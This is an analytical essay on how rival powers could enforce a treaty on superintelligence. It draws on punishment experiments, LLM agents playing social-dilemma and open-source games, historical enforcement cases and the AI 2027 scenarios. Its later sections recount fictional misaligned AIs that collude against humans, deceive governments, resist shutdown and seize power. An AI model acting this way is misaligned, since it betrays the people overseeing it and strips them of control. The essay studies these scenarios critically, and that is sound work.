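The stakes in these experiments were small. The students at Brown earned about $24.50 on average in the main part of their experiment, so they could try a punishment system and learn from the results without losing much. A government that chose the worse of two ways to enforce a treaty on superintelligence might not be able to choose again.

The players were also equally strong, which made cheats easy to punish. In a sanctioning group of 12, a player who contributed nothing while the others contributed everything would gain about 17 tokens. If each of the other 11 spent a single token on punishment, the cheat would lose 33. However long it went on cheating, it could not use its gains to disable the punishers or take over the pot. In the repeated-game model's terms, q, the chance that a violation would bring a decisive advantage, was zero. The success of informal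 sanctions in these experiments therefore seems to support decentralised enforcement fairly well where victims can still retaliate, but it is weak evidence about races in which one violation could bring a decisive advantage.

The experiments also make both player punishment and automatic fines look more reliable than they would be between rival powers, because every group already had a supreme enforcer in the experimenter. When a player spent a token on punishment, the software deducted three tokens from the victim, who could not refuse. When a group voted for automatic fines, the software imposed them exactly as agreed. In contrast, a state's sanctions may not hurt their target, and an enforcer built by states may not follow its instructions.

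A closer test would let players spend their gains from cheating on protection from punishment, and would let them appoint one player to hold the fines, who could choose to keep them. It would show whether people still want a central punisher who could rob them, and whether they manage to cooperate without one when cheating could make a player invulnerable.

### AI agents choosing whether to punish

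Researchers have also put AI agents into these games. An early paper, *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), also known as *Get It in Writing*, proposed letting agents that learn by trial and error make binding contracts with each other. If the contracts are assumed to be binding, the agents' success can show how much enforcement is worth to them, but not who would enforce the contracts outside the simulation.

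In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave language models the same choice that Gürerk and his co-authors had given people, between joining a group with sanctions and joining one without. Each simulation had seven agents and lasted 15 rounds. The tokens, rewards and punishments worked as in the original experiment. The agents could not talk to each other, and the researchers did not tell them what to aim for.

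| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Choices of the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini (medium effort) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, generally cooperated less than the others. The o1-mini agents often justified contributing nothing by saying it would maximise their own earnings, and their cooperation eventually collapsed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found similar patterns when they varied the rules and the wording for Llama and o1-mini.

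This is poor evidence that more capable AIs will be worse at keeping agreements. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The high-effort version of o3-mini ran only once, as did one of the o1 models. An AI negotiating for a government would also have instructions about what to achieve, so how models behave without a stated goal may not matter much.

All the models gave more rewards than punishments, while people did the reverse. GPT-4o agents nearly always joined the sanctioning group and then punished nobody. They cooperated well, but there were no free riders, so it is unclear whether they would have deterred one. The medium-effort o3-mini agents always joined the sanctioning group, yet most of them kept contributing only about half of their tokens. Agents that willingly join an enforcement system may therefore not comply fully or punish effectively.

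Punishment could also do more harm than good. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned about 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. With the same contributions and no punishment, they would have earned roughly 47.5. They lost the difference to penalties, each of which took one token from the punisher and three from the target. People did something similar in the first round of the 2006 experiment, but they soon needed to punish much less.

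### AI agents reading each other's programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, examined whether AI systems can use the transparent commitments of game theory. They first tested whether language models could understand programs that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They took 239 such programs from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when they removed informative class names from the code and 84% of the time when they scrambled nearly all the names, so it was not simply recognising famous strategies by their labels.

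An error rate of about one in six would be far too high for a treaty, although later models may well do better. The test was also easier than inspecting a rival's AI. Nobody had written these programs to fool an inspector, and a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator might still retaliate permanently after any accidental violation.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, run on the language model Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Each program could read the other's code while it played. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds, and after each game the agents saw the results and their opponent's code and wrote new programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

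Agents with deceptive instructions tried to exploit their opponents more often and were the only ones to use feints with any frequency, but they did little better than those opponents. Cooperative agents lost some points to the other types but defended themselves reasonably well, mostly by writing countermeasures against their opponent's previous program. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents.

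The agents' programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first game, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the other side's previous move. The agents could have used a program equilibrium, but they mostly came to rely on ordinary retaliation. Retaliation works well in a game of ten equal rounds, where no single betrayal can bring a decisive advantage.

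Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average scores to model a population in which more successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle into either cooperation or deception, depending on its initial mix of types. They repeated the modelling with a game in which two players collect coins on a grid and each loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. In that game, the agents that simply maximised their score displaced both other types. Cooperation among AI agents may therefore depend heavily on the game and on which agents are common at the start, even when their code is fully visible.

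These games had only two players, so the agents could not form a coalition against a cheat or appoint a third agent to punish cheating. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest adding more players to study coalitions, including collusion by two agents against a third. Such an experiment could also offer the agents a central enforcer at different prices, as Kamei and colleagues did with people, and vary how easily that enforcer could turn against them.

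## The historical record of enforcement between rival polities

In the laboratory, the experimenter made sure that every punishment took effect. Rival states and cities have had no outside party to do this, yet some of their agreements have held for decades. Proponents of a negotiated singleton cite the American states and the members of the European Union (EU) as rivals that created a shared enforcer with power over them. In other cases, the parties kept their own forces and punished violations themselves.

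| Agreement | Who detected violations | Who punished them | Did the parties pool hard power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval merchant guilds | Merchants and guild officers | The guilds, by embargo | No |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) | Member states, which take complaints to a panel | The state that complained, by restricting trade | No |
| New START, a nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia | Each side | Each side, by withholding its own cooperation | No |
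| American states, 1781–1789 | Congress | Nobody, in practice | Very little |
| American states, 1789–1861 | Federal officials and courts | Federal courts, with state militias in reserve | Partly |
| European Union | EU officials, other members and private litigants | EU courts, by fines | No |

### Medieval merchants and their embargoes

Medieval rulers wanted the tax that foreign merchants' trade brought, so they promised the merchants protection. But once the merchants had come, a ruler could seize their goods or save money by letting others rob them. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) used historical records and a repeated-game model to explain how rulers made this promise believable. Their answer was the merchant guild, which could stop its members from trading with a city.

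Greif's later chapter on the subject, *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, shows that once a city has about as many merchants as it can use, the last few add almost nothing to its trade, so mistreated merchants cannot protect themselves simply by staying away.

Suppose a city's trade is worth 10,000 a year. The city collects 1,000 of this in tax and spends 400 on protecting merchants, so it keeps 600. If it stops protecting 1% of the merchants, it saves 4 in the first year but loses those merchants for good. If their absence cuts the city's trade by only 1, its income falls by 0.06 a year, and it takes 67 years to lose what it saved. Even if word spreads and ten merchants leave for each one the city mistreats, the city can still profit by mistreating fewer.

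The city could save at most 400 by abandoning all the merchants, but if they all left, it would then lose 600 a year for as long as the embargo lasted. Under the threat of a permanent embargo, a city would keep its promise if it valued each year's income at more than 40% of the previous year's.

An embargo becomes harder to sustain as it takes effect. Each remaining merchant is more valuable to the city, so the city can offer generous terms to anyone who breaks the embargo, and it has good reason to honour them. A guild therefore needed a way to punish members who broke the embargo, and many guilds could revoke valuable trading privileges in their home towns.

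German merchants in Bruges took decades to organise themselves in this way. In 1280, after repeated abuses, they and most other foreign merchants moved their trade to another town. Bruges made a new agreement two years later, but honoured it only for the well-organised Italians and Spaniards. The Germans' office in Bruges had no power over merchants back in Germany, so the city could safely ignore its threats.

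After Norwegians plundered a German ship in 1284, German towns stopped sending food to Norway and posted ships in the Danish Straits to catch smugglers. The resulting famine forced the Norwegians to make amends. Bremen refused to join the embargo, so the other towns expelled its merchants from every German trading office abroad. By 1307 the Germans could embargo Bruges without help from other foreigners, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed. In 1358 their league of towns, the Hansa, threatened anyone who broke a new embargo with permanent exclusion. Bruges offered Cologne special privileges to defect, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

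The Hansa had no authority over foreign rulers, and it could punish them only because its members had accepted strict discipline from one another. Similarly, in the experiment by Traulsen and colleagues, players came to rely on a police force once it also fined those who did not support it. Enforcement shared among many parties may still require the enforcers to be strongly organised.

Embargoes could also fail. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he promised compensation and better treatment, so Genoa lifted the ban and its merchants returned in large numbers. He then failed to protect them. Many died, and the damage came to 200,000 lire, a huge sum. When a later ruler invited Italian merchants to return, they refused to rely on a promise alone. The threat of another embargo had not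 prevented the second betrayal, but the Genoese survived as a trading power and could learn from it.

The historical evidence for the guild theory is suggestive but not conclusive. Many historians have seen guilds mainly as a way to gain privileges and monopoly profits. Greif replies that this would not explain why powerful rulers encouraged foreign merchants to organise, or why trade grew when they did. For example, Genoese trade with North Africa never exceeded 500 lire a year before a security agreement in 1161, then rose to 1,057 lire and stayed there. The agreement also cut customs duties, but only slightly.

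Greif accepts that the Hansa later used its power to crush competing traders. A coalition that can punish a cheating ruler can also punish people who have done nothing wrong, so an enforcer may abuse its power without holding a monopoly of force. Guilds eventually became less important for security because larger states took over protecting their merchants abroad. Authority became more centralised within each state, but many states remained, and they still had to enforce their agreements with one another.

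### Enforcement by exclusion

Legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that embargoes like these belong to a wider class of law enforcement they call outcasting, which denies people who break the rules the benefits of cooperation and membership without using physical force. Medieval Iceland had a legislature and courts but no police. It forbade people to help an outlaw, but it also let private citizens kill him. The medieval Church could bar a sinner from its sacraments and, in serious cases, forbid other Christians to eat or do business with him.

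Hathaway and Shapiro argue that international bodies usually make or interpret the rules and leave member states to enforce them by excluding violators. They were answering critics who say that international law is not really law because no world police force enforces it. Even the United Nations depends on its members to enforce its decisions. Its founders intended it to have its own troops to call on, but Hathaway and Shapiro found that no member had ever signed the agreement needed to provide them. In the Korean War and the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council approved the use of force and national armies did the fighting.

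The WTO is one of the most developed examples of enforcement between rival polities. A government that believes another has broken the trade rules can bring a complaint, and a panel rules on it. If the panel upholds the complaint and the other government refuses to comply, the WTO can authorise the complainant to withdraw trade benefits up to a set value. The complainant can choose not to do so, and the WTO imposes no penalty of its own.

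Trade retaliation works badly as a means of enforcement when the winner of a dispute is much weaker than the loser. Hathaway and Shapiro describe a case that Antigua won against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling. Antigua was allowed to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, much less than it had asked for, but had not done so when they wrote. It bought 58% of its imports from the United States and relied on American military protection. A treaty enforced by retaliation would work better between two great powers that could each do the other serious economic harm, but it would still protect smaller countries poorly.

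A treaty can make excluding a violator more effective by requiring every member to take part. Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, the parties can suspend a violator's right to trade in certain chemicals, and none of them may then trade those chemicals with it. The treaty makes this trade a benefit that the parties can withdraw, because they cannot easily deny a violator the protection of the ozone layer itself.

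The WTO's recent history shows that one member can disable a shared judge that has no power of its own. The Appellate Body, which hears appeals from panels, needs three members for each case. The United States accused it of exceeding its authority and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few members remained. A government that loses before a panel can now stop the ruling from taking effect by lodging an appeal that nobody can hear, so the winner cannot get permission to retaliate. In 2020 the EU, China and several other members agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but the United States stayed out.

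One powerful member therefore disabled the court without breaking a treaty limit or fighting anyone. An enforcer with its own hard power might have been able to resist. But the members could have used the same weakness to stop a court that really had exceeded its authority.

Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge two limits of exclusion that would be serious in a contest over AI. It hurts only a country that benefits from cooperation, and they observed that Burma's government had isolated itself so much that other countries had little left to withdraw. It also cannot physically stop anyone. A port can order an unsafe ship to stay, but if the crew tries to leave, somebody has to use force. A power whose AIs could supply everything it needed would have little to fear from a trade ban, and a ban would not stop it from finishing a weapon.

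They also argue that a police force able to compel sovereign states would contradict the nature of international law. This is a reasonable defence of international law as law, but it does not reassure a country that expects a violation to end its sovereignty.

### New START

Violations of New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, would have been much more dangerous than an illegal tariff. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's nuclear sites. *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation.

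Russia then stopped sending the data the treaty required, and the United States responded by withholding its own. Yet both governments said they were still observing the limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). If they were telling the truth, the limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years. Their claims are hard to verify because satellites can count missile silos and submarines but not the warheads on each missile.

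The incentives make their claims fairly believable. A few hundred extra warheads would not have let either side destroy the other's submarines at sea, so a cheater would still have faced devastating retaliation. The other side could also have loaded more warheads onto its own missiles in response. The chance that a violation would bring a decisive advantage, q in the repeated-game model, was therefore very low, and a treaty can survive poor verification when a cheater gains so little.

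The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China has refused to take part. The Los Angeles Times puts its arsenal at more than 600 warheads, up from 200 in 2020. Russia wants a wider treaty to cover Britain and France. An agreement between two powers can lose its value because a third is growing, even if both keep it.

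Trump also said the treaty was being "grossly violated", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US urges three-way Russia, China nuclear deal, after treaty ends*. No neutral body could rule on such accusations the way a WTO panel could in a trade dispute, so each side had to judge the other's conduct for itself.

It was unclear what arrangement, if any, followed New START's expiry. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. But the White House press secretary knew of no agreement to keep to the old terms, and Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said it was hard to imagine an informal extension. Both governments agreed in February that they should start talks soon. In late September, Peskov complained that the talks should already have begun, as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia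 Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). No nuclear arms treaty between the two countries remained in force.

Both sides could still defend themselves because they had kept the forces they relied on to deter each other. If they had handed those forces to a joint body, they would have had to agree on how to take them back, which gives cautious governments a reason to avoid pooling their forces.

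### The American states

The early American union gives proponents of a single enforcer some of their best evidence. Under the Articles of Confederation, which took effect in 1781, Congress could ask the thirteen states for money and troops but could not compel them to provide either. Congress could easily detect violations because it knew what each state had paid, but nobody could punish the states, and they paid only part of what Congress requested. Any amendment needed every state's consent, so Rhode Island alone blocked a federal tax on imports in 1782.

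Delegates met in Philadelphia in 1787 to design a stronger national government. They considered letting Congress use force against a state that failed in its duties, but James Madison objected that this would look more like a declaration of war than a punishment. The constitution they wrote lets the federal government tax and prosecute individuals directly, so a federal court can fine a smuggler in Virginia without overpowering the state. The federal government therefore needed much less force in ordinary times, although this did not settle what would happen if a whole state resisted.

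The states gave up important military powers, including the right to keep regular troops in peacetime without the consent of Congress. But they kept their militias, which were much larger than the federal army. Madison estimated in 1788 that the federal government could support an army of 30,000 at most, and that it would face nearly half a million militiamen if it tried to oppress the states. When President Washington put down a tax revolt in Pennsylvania in 1794, he used militia from four states. In the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to put their militias under federal command.

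In his 1995 article *The Philadelphian system*, the political scientist Daniel Deudney argued that the American Union between 1787 and 1861 was not a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, but that its members were too closely bound together to count as independent states. He called this structure "negarchy" and placed it between anarchy and hierarchy. Deudney thinks a theory of security should deal with both despotism at home and attack from abroad, the same two dangers that parties to an AI-enforced treaty would fear.

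The claim that the American states handed control of hard power to a new federal government is only partly true of the union they negotiated, because they agreed only to divide that control. The National Interest's *In Our Own Image* dates this first American system from 1789 to 1861, when its tensions ended in civil war. The war killed more than 600,000 people and left no doubt that the federal government was supreme. Proponents of the singleton argument can fairly say that divided force eventually proved unstable. But federal supremacy was settled by military victory rather than agreement, so the precedent resembles domination by one side more than a negotiated singleton.

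The states were also much less hostile to one another than today's great powers are. They had some violent border disputes, but they shared a language and a legal tradition and had just won a war on the same side.

### The European Union

France and Germany were rivals that had fought three major wars in seventy years. In 1951, they agreed with Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, partly because no country could prepare for war without them. They shared control over the materials for weapons but left the weapons themselves under national control. Joint control of AI chips would be a modern equivalent.

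The same six countries, including West Germany, then tried to create a common army. They signed a treaty in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. European countries have since pooled much else, including trade policy and, in most cases, their currency, but they still command their own armed forces.

The EU nevertheless has powerful courts. National judges apply EU law in ordinary cases, so a government that defies it may have to defy its own courts too. The EU's Court of Justice can also fine member states. In 2021 it ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for failing to suspend a disciplinary body for judges. Poland didn't pay, so the European Commission, which runs the EU's administration, deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. In Hathaway and Shapiro's terms this is a kind of outcasting, and it worked without soldiers because the EU controlled money that Poland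 wanted.

The EU shows that former enemies can accept a common court with real penalties while keeping separate armies, so it is poor evidence that rivals must pool hard power to bind one another. But the United States protected most of the founding members through NATO and had troops in West Germany from the start. Its overwhelming force may have made it safe for the French to trust the Germans. Someone who believes that such agreements need a single enforcer could argue that the United States played that role in Western Europe.

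### Federations and outside threats

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that separate states form a federation only when two conditions hold. Some leaders must want to expand their territory but be unable or unwilling to do so by conquest. Others must be willing to give up some independence, either because of an outside military threat or because they hope to share in conquests or other gains abroad. The American states had British and Spanish territory on their borders. Western Europe faced the Soviet Union, but NATO dealt with much of that threat, which may help explain why the plan for a common army failed.

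A union of the whole world would have no foreign enemy, so if Riker is right, the usual motive for pooling armies would be missing. His rule covers separate states that join together, not a country such as Belgium, which became a federation to avoid breaking up. He also generalised from a modest number of cases, none of which involved weapons that could destroy every party at once.

Proponents might answer that a shared danger, such as an AI that nobody controls, could push rivals to unite as a foreign army would. It could supply some of the motive, but the incentives would differ. A foreign army is most dangerous to a small state that stays outside the union, so that state has a good reason to join. A runaway AI would threaten members and outsiders alike, so each government could hope to benefit from the others' restraint while continuing its own AI work. In an AI race, much of the danger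 would also come from the countries that were supposed to unite.

### Exit, scope and decisive violations

Most agreements that rivals joined freely also let them leave. A WTO member can withdraw with six months' notice, and either party could have left New START with three months'. An EU member that wants to leave normally has two years to negotiate its departure, and Britain left this way in 2020. The American constitution did not say whether a state could secede, and the Union went to war to stop the southern states from leaving. None of these cases shows great powers knowingly and permanently giving up the means to leave an agreement.

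The evidence on whether deals widen is mixed. Small agreements can build up over decades, but they do not guarantee further ones, and earlier ones can be lost. European cooperation spread from coal and steel to much of economic life, as proponents would expect, but after more than seventy years it has not produced a common army. The American and Russian sides accepted a series of arms limits from 1972 onward, but by February 2026 none remained.

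No enforcer in any of these cases was an AI, so some past failures may be poor guides to the future. News from Persia could take months to reach Genoa, and American and Russian inspectors needed permission to look inside each other's missiles. AI might make violations much easier to detect, whoever does the enforcing, but it might also remove a safeguard. The governors who refused to lend their militias in 1812 could limit the federal government because it needed their men, whereas an AI that controlled its own weapons would not need anyone else's soldiers.

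The historical record also contains little evidence about violations that could be decisive, because few past violators could hope to overpower everyone else. The closest precedent may be the period when only the United States had the atomic bomb. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activities and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed.

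Better inspection would have helped, but the handover would still have been dangerous because one side had to give up its protection first. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the two powers came to rely on deterrence.

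## Scenarios in which rival AIs build a joint enforcer

No rival powers have ever handed their forces to a shared machine, so some forecasters have tried to imagine in detail how it could happen. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about the arrival of superintelligence with two endings. In both endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to carry out a treaty.

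Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they started over many times. They call much of it guesswork and don't recommend either ending. Their method tests whether a chain of events is coherent. A writer who has to decide who builds the enforcer, on whose chips and under whose inspection, may find that a step that seemed plausible in the abstract makes no sense.

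A coherent story can still be very unlikely. If it has ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all of them happen is only about 11%. Other paths might lead to the same ending, but a single story cannot show how many. Coherence is also a weaker test when the AIs in the story are smarter than the writers. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

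Scenarios can also assume the hardest step, which is finding the political will for an agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, proposed delaying superintelligence to 2040. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a scenario meant to stress-test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy needs. The treaties in *AI 2027* are open to a similar objection, because extremely persuasive AIs supply much of the political will.

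### The race ending

In one ending, a fictional American company races ahead with an AI called Agent-5. Both Agent-5 and DeepCent-2, the leading Chinese AI, are misaligned, meaning that they have goals their developers did not intend. In early 2028, the two AIs agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 then convinces American generals that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same case about America in Beijing, and both countries rearm rapidly.

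In 2029 the AIs propose a settlement in which both countries replace them with Consensus-1, an AI that is supposed to want America and China to flourish. The AIs design it and its hardware together, and each country swaps its old chips for new ones under international monitoring. The bargain is actually between the two AIs, which are misaligned and would rather not fight each other. Consensus-1 inherits their goals and has no rival. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

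This is a negotiated singleton in the narrow sense. But it is weak evidence that arms races drive rivals towards a joint enforcer, because the AIs stoked this arms race themselves after they began to cooperate. They had also cooperated for about a year before Consensus-1 existed. The danger that humans would shut them both down presumably helped keep them allied.

### How the handover would work

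According to an appendix to *AI 2027*, the first step in building a joint enforcer is to design an AI that either pursues a compromise between the parties' interests or always obeys their treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this is impossible today but would be easy once people knew how to control a superintelligence, because a developer who could make one follow a company's written rules could also make it follow a treaty.

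The second step, replacing the old AIs, is harder because either side might attack partway through. But if one side breaks the deal when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight both its rival and the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the new AI.

Suppose each side's infrastructure has a fighting strength of 100, and both have converted a share r of it to the joint enforcer. A side that breaks the deal still controls 100(1 − r) and faces 100(1 + r). That is 70 against 130 when r is 30%, and 50 against 150 when r is 50%. Each additional chip converted makes breaking the deal less attractive, which offers an answer to the problem of building an enforcer while everyone is still armed.

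Faking the conversion doesn't help much either. A side that had secretly converted nothing could attack with 100, but its rival would have 70 of its own plus 30 bound by the treaty, so the odds would be the same as before the handover began. The danger is that one side has sabotaged the new AI to secretly favor it. The saboteur could then attack with 130 against 70, and every chip the honest side had converted would weaken its position. These sums ignore surprise and assume that strengths add up, but they show why each side needs to know whom the new AI serves.

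Kokotajlo and colleagues accept that either government could easily hide data centres running forbidden AIs. They argue that hiding them would become very risky once most of a country's infrastructure ran the new AI, because the government's own machines would be searching for its secret sites.

This mechanism may not require a single joint enforcer. Cheating is dangerous for a government because its own machines would resist, and two separate national AIs could have the same effect if each were bound by the treaty and checked by the other side. The countries would then have to check two systems instead of one, and the two might interpret the treaty differently. But neither country would depend on a single design that could fail everywhere at once.

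### The treaty and the world government

In the slowdown ending, the American company discovers that its AI is misaligned, shuts it down, and eventually builds a trustworthy one, Safer-4. Before that, in December 2027, American and Chinese diplomats consider an AI pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. An appendix describes how they could verify a deal. Inspectors could check that chips were switched off, which is reliable but expensive. They could also seal each chip in a tamper-resistant box with a device that reports what the chip is doing, if each side helped to design the devices and watched the other install them. None of this requires a joint successor AI. But neither government is convinced that verification would expose cheating, and neither wants to look weak, so they do nothing.

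The AIs make the deal instead. In July 2028 DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray the Chinese government, and agrees with Safer-4 to divide the resources of space according to each side's strength. Safer-4 gets most of them. DeepCent-2 also offers to let Safer-4 replace China's government with an American puppet in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources.

The rival AIs write a decoy treaty for the public alongside the real agreement. The White House knows the real terms, but Beijing knows only the decoy. Consensus-1 must enforce both, regardless of any later orders or retraining, and the new chips can run only Consensus-1. Once a large majority of chips on both sides run it, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war.

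At this point the two countries' machines are one enforcer in practice, because they all follow the same treaty over either government's orders. The arrangement is therefore close to a singleton in the narrow sense, even though hard power looks divided because each country still has its own government and its own machines.

The world government comes later. Around 2030, China's AIs sabotage its efforts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup follows. Countries then join a federal world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. One party uses the treaty to overthrow the other, rather than both agreeing to widen it until it covers everything. This is closer to domination by a runaway country than to a settlement between rivals.

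The winning side's elected institutions may not control the outcome. A committee of American officials and technology executives controls Safer-4, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think the committee could plausibly either hand this power to those institutions or keep it for good.

### Three AIs divide space

AI Futures Project's follow-up scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, changes some of these assumptions. Steven Veld wrote it during a research fellowship and based it on the state of the industry at the start of 2026. The leading American company now has two close competitors, and its misaligned AI, Agent-4, resists being shut down.

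Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, forms an alliance with the Chinese AI Deep-2, and then leaks itself to the world. More than a dozen governments start using it. In December 2027 Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response to further AI progress. Agent-4 and Deep-2 then offer a settlement to Elara-3, the AI that the United States has come to rely on and that does serve American interests. Deep-2 gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 gets 25% for the United States and its allies, along with freedom to act as it chooses on Earth.

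These terms are surprising because the United States and Elara-3 would probably win a war. Veld explains that Elara-3 cares about the people who would die and dislikes gambling more than the other two do. Fearon's range of settlements gives a rough idea of how strong these motives would have to be. The misaligned AIs put their chance of taking over at 10%. If we treat that as their chance of winning a war, the Americans would have to expect the war to do them damage worth at least 65% of everything at stake, or be extremely cautious, to accept a share of only 25%. An enforcer would make such terms permanent, so the side that fears war more could be stuck with a bad deal even if it is much stronger.

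Consensus-1 is again the enforcer, but it needs special chips, which take nearly a year to make in sufficient numbers. Until then, the parties shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. Inspectors from several countries watch the data centres that stay open, and intelligence agencies hope that any hidden data centres hold less than 5% of all AI computing power.

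*AI 2027* suggests that a hidden cluster with 5% of the computing power could do AI research about 5% as fast. A cheat with all the hidden chips would therefore need a year to make the progress that used to take about two and a half weeks. Even that could matter, because the leading American companies in the story start only a month apart and research speeds up enormously during 2027.

For most of 2028, the rivals enforce the treaty by inspecting one another, backed by the threat of renewed conflict. Veld says the AIs want to replace this arrangement because it is expensive and because it is unstable, since one side might still gain a decisive advantage. The first reason weakens by the spring, when auditors have devices that can confirm that a server isn't training AI. The parties can then reconnect their chips while Consensus-1 is only starting to spread. The risk of a decisive advantage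 remains, and it also made retaliation fail in the repeated-game model. But earlier in the story, Agent-4 and Deep-2 keep their alliance without an enforcer because neither could seize power alone.

### How much the three endings add up to

The three endings with the same enforcer are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Veld took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who helped write the original, were heavily involved in choosing the events of the follow-up. Veld also let the deal hold partly because this was easier to model than the war that might have followed its collapse.

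He tried two alternatives, an ending without Consensus-1 and one in which it protected the interests of many nations. Both "ran into various problems", and he was unsure whether this revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination. Knowing what the problems were would be much more useful, because people who favour decentralised enforcement could then try to solve them. The follow-up shows that the idea of a joint enforcer survives some changes to the story's assumptions, but it adds little independent support for the claim that rivals need one.

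In comments published with Veld's scenario, Kokotajlo found its rush from upheaval to a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar things happen quite often in the tabletop exercises his group runs. These role-playing exercises are better evidence than a story in one respect, because no single author controls every decision. But Kokotajlo is describing his own group's exercises, and a treaty does not necessarily create a joint enforcer.

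The scenarios also combine two outcomes that could occur separately. A single enforcer emerges, and people are deceived about whose interests it serves.

| Ending | Parties to the real bargain | Governments deceived about it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 | Both | Consensus-1 kills almost everyone |
| Slowdown | Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 | China's | World government under American control |
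| Follow-up | Elara-3, Agent-4 and Deep-2 | All except the US leadership | American-led world government, with 75% of space left to misaligned AIs |

In each of these endings, at least one government does not knowingly accept the enforcer it gets. Veld says the deceived leaders in his story agree because they think the treaty is much narrower than it is, because the AIs can easily trick them, and because they have few options besides war. China's leaders would hardly have signed the slowdown treaty if they had known it provided for their overthrow. The scenarios illustrate why AIs might want a joint enforcer, but they are poor evidence that informed governments would agree to one.

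Several enforcers might not prevent the deception. In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Lukas Finnveden argues that several misaligned superintelligences could probably coordinate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Two national AIs that were supposed to police each other could do the same. However, governments that could reliably check a successor's goals might build a single honest enforcer.

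### Critics and alternatives

In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen doubts that Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart would manage to build a successor together, because the weaker AI could not tell whether the stronger one was deceiving it during the design work. Gatlen also thinks that goals buried in neural networks may be too hard to merge, at least in the time available. This second objection applies mainly to the race ending, since the successor in the slowdown ending only has to enforce a division of resources.

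Gatlen suggests a lottery as an alternative. Suppose a fight would have a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 the winner, and a 10% chance of leaving the Chinese AI the winner. They could instead agree to a lottery that gives Agent-5 an 80% chance of survival and the Chinese AI a 20% chance, with the loser deleted. Each would double its chance of survival. But as Gatlen recognises, someone would have to make sure that the loser was deleted, and Powell found the same weakness in lotteries over territory. The lottery would also still leave a single dominant AI.

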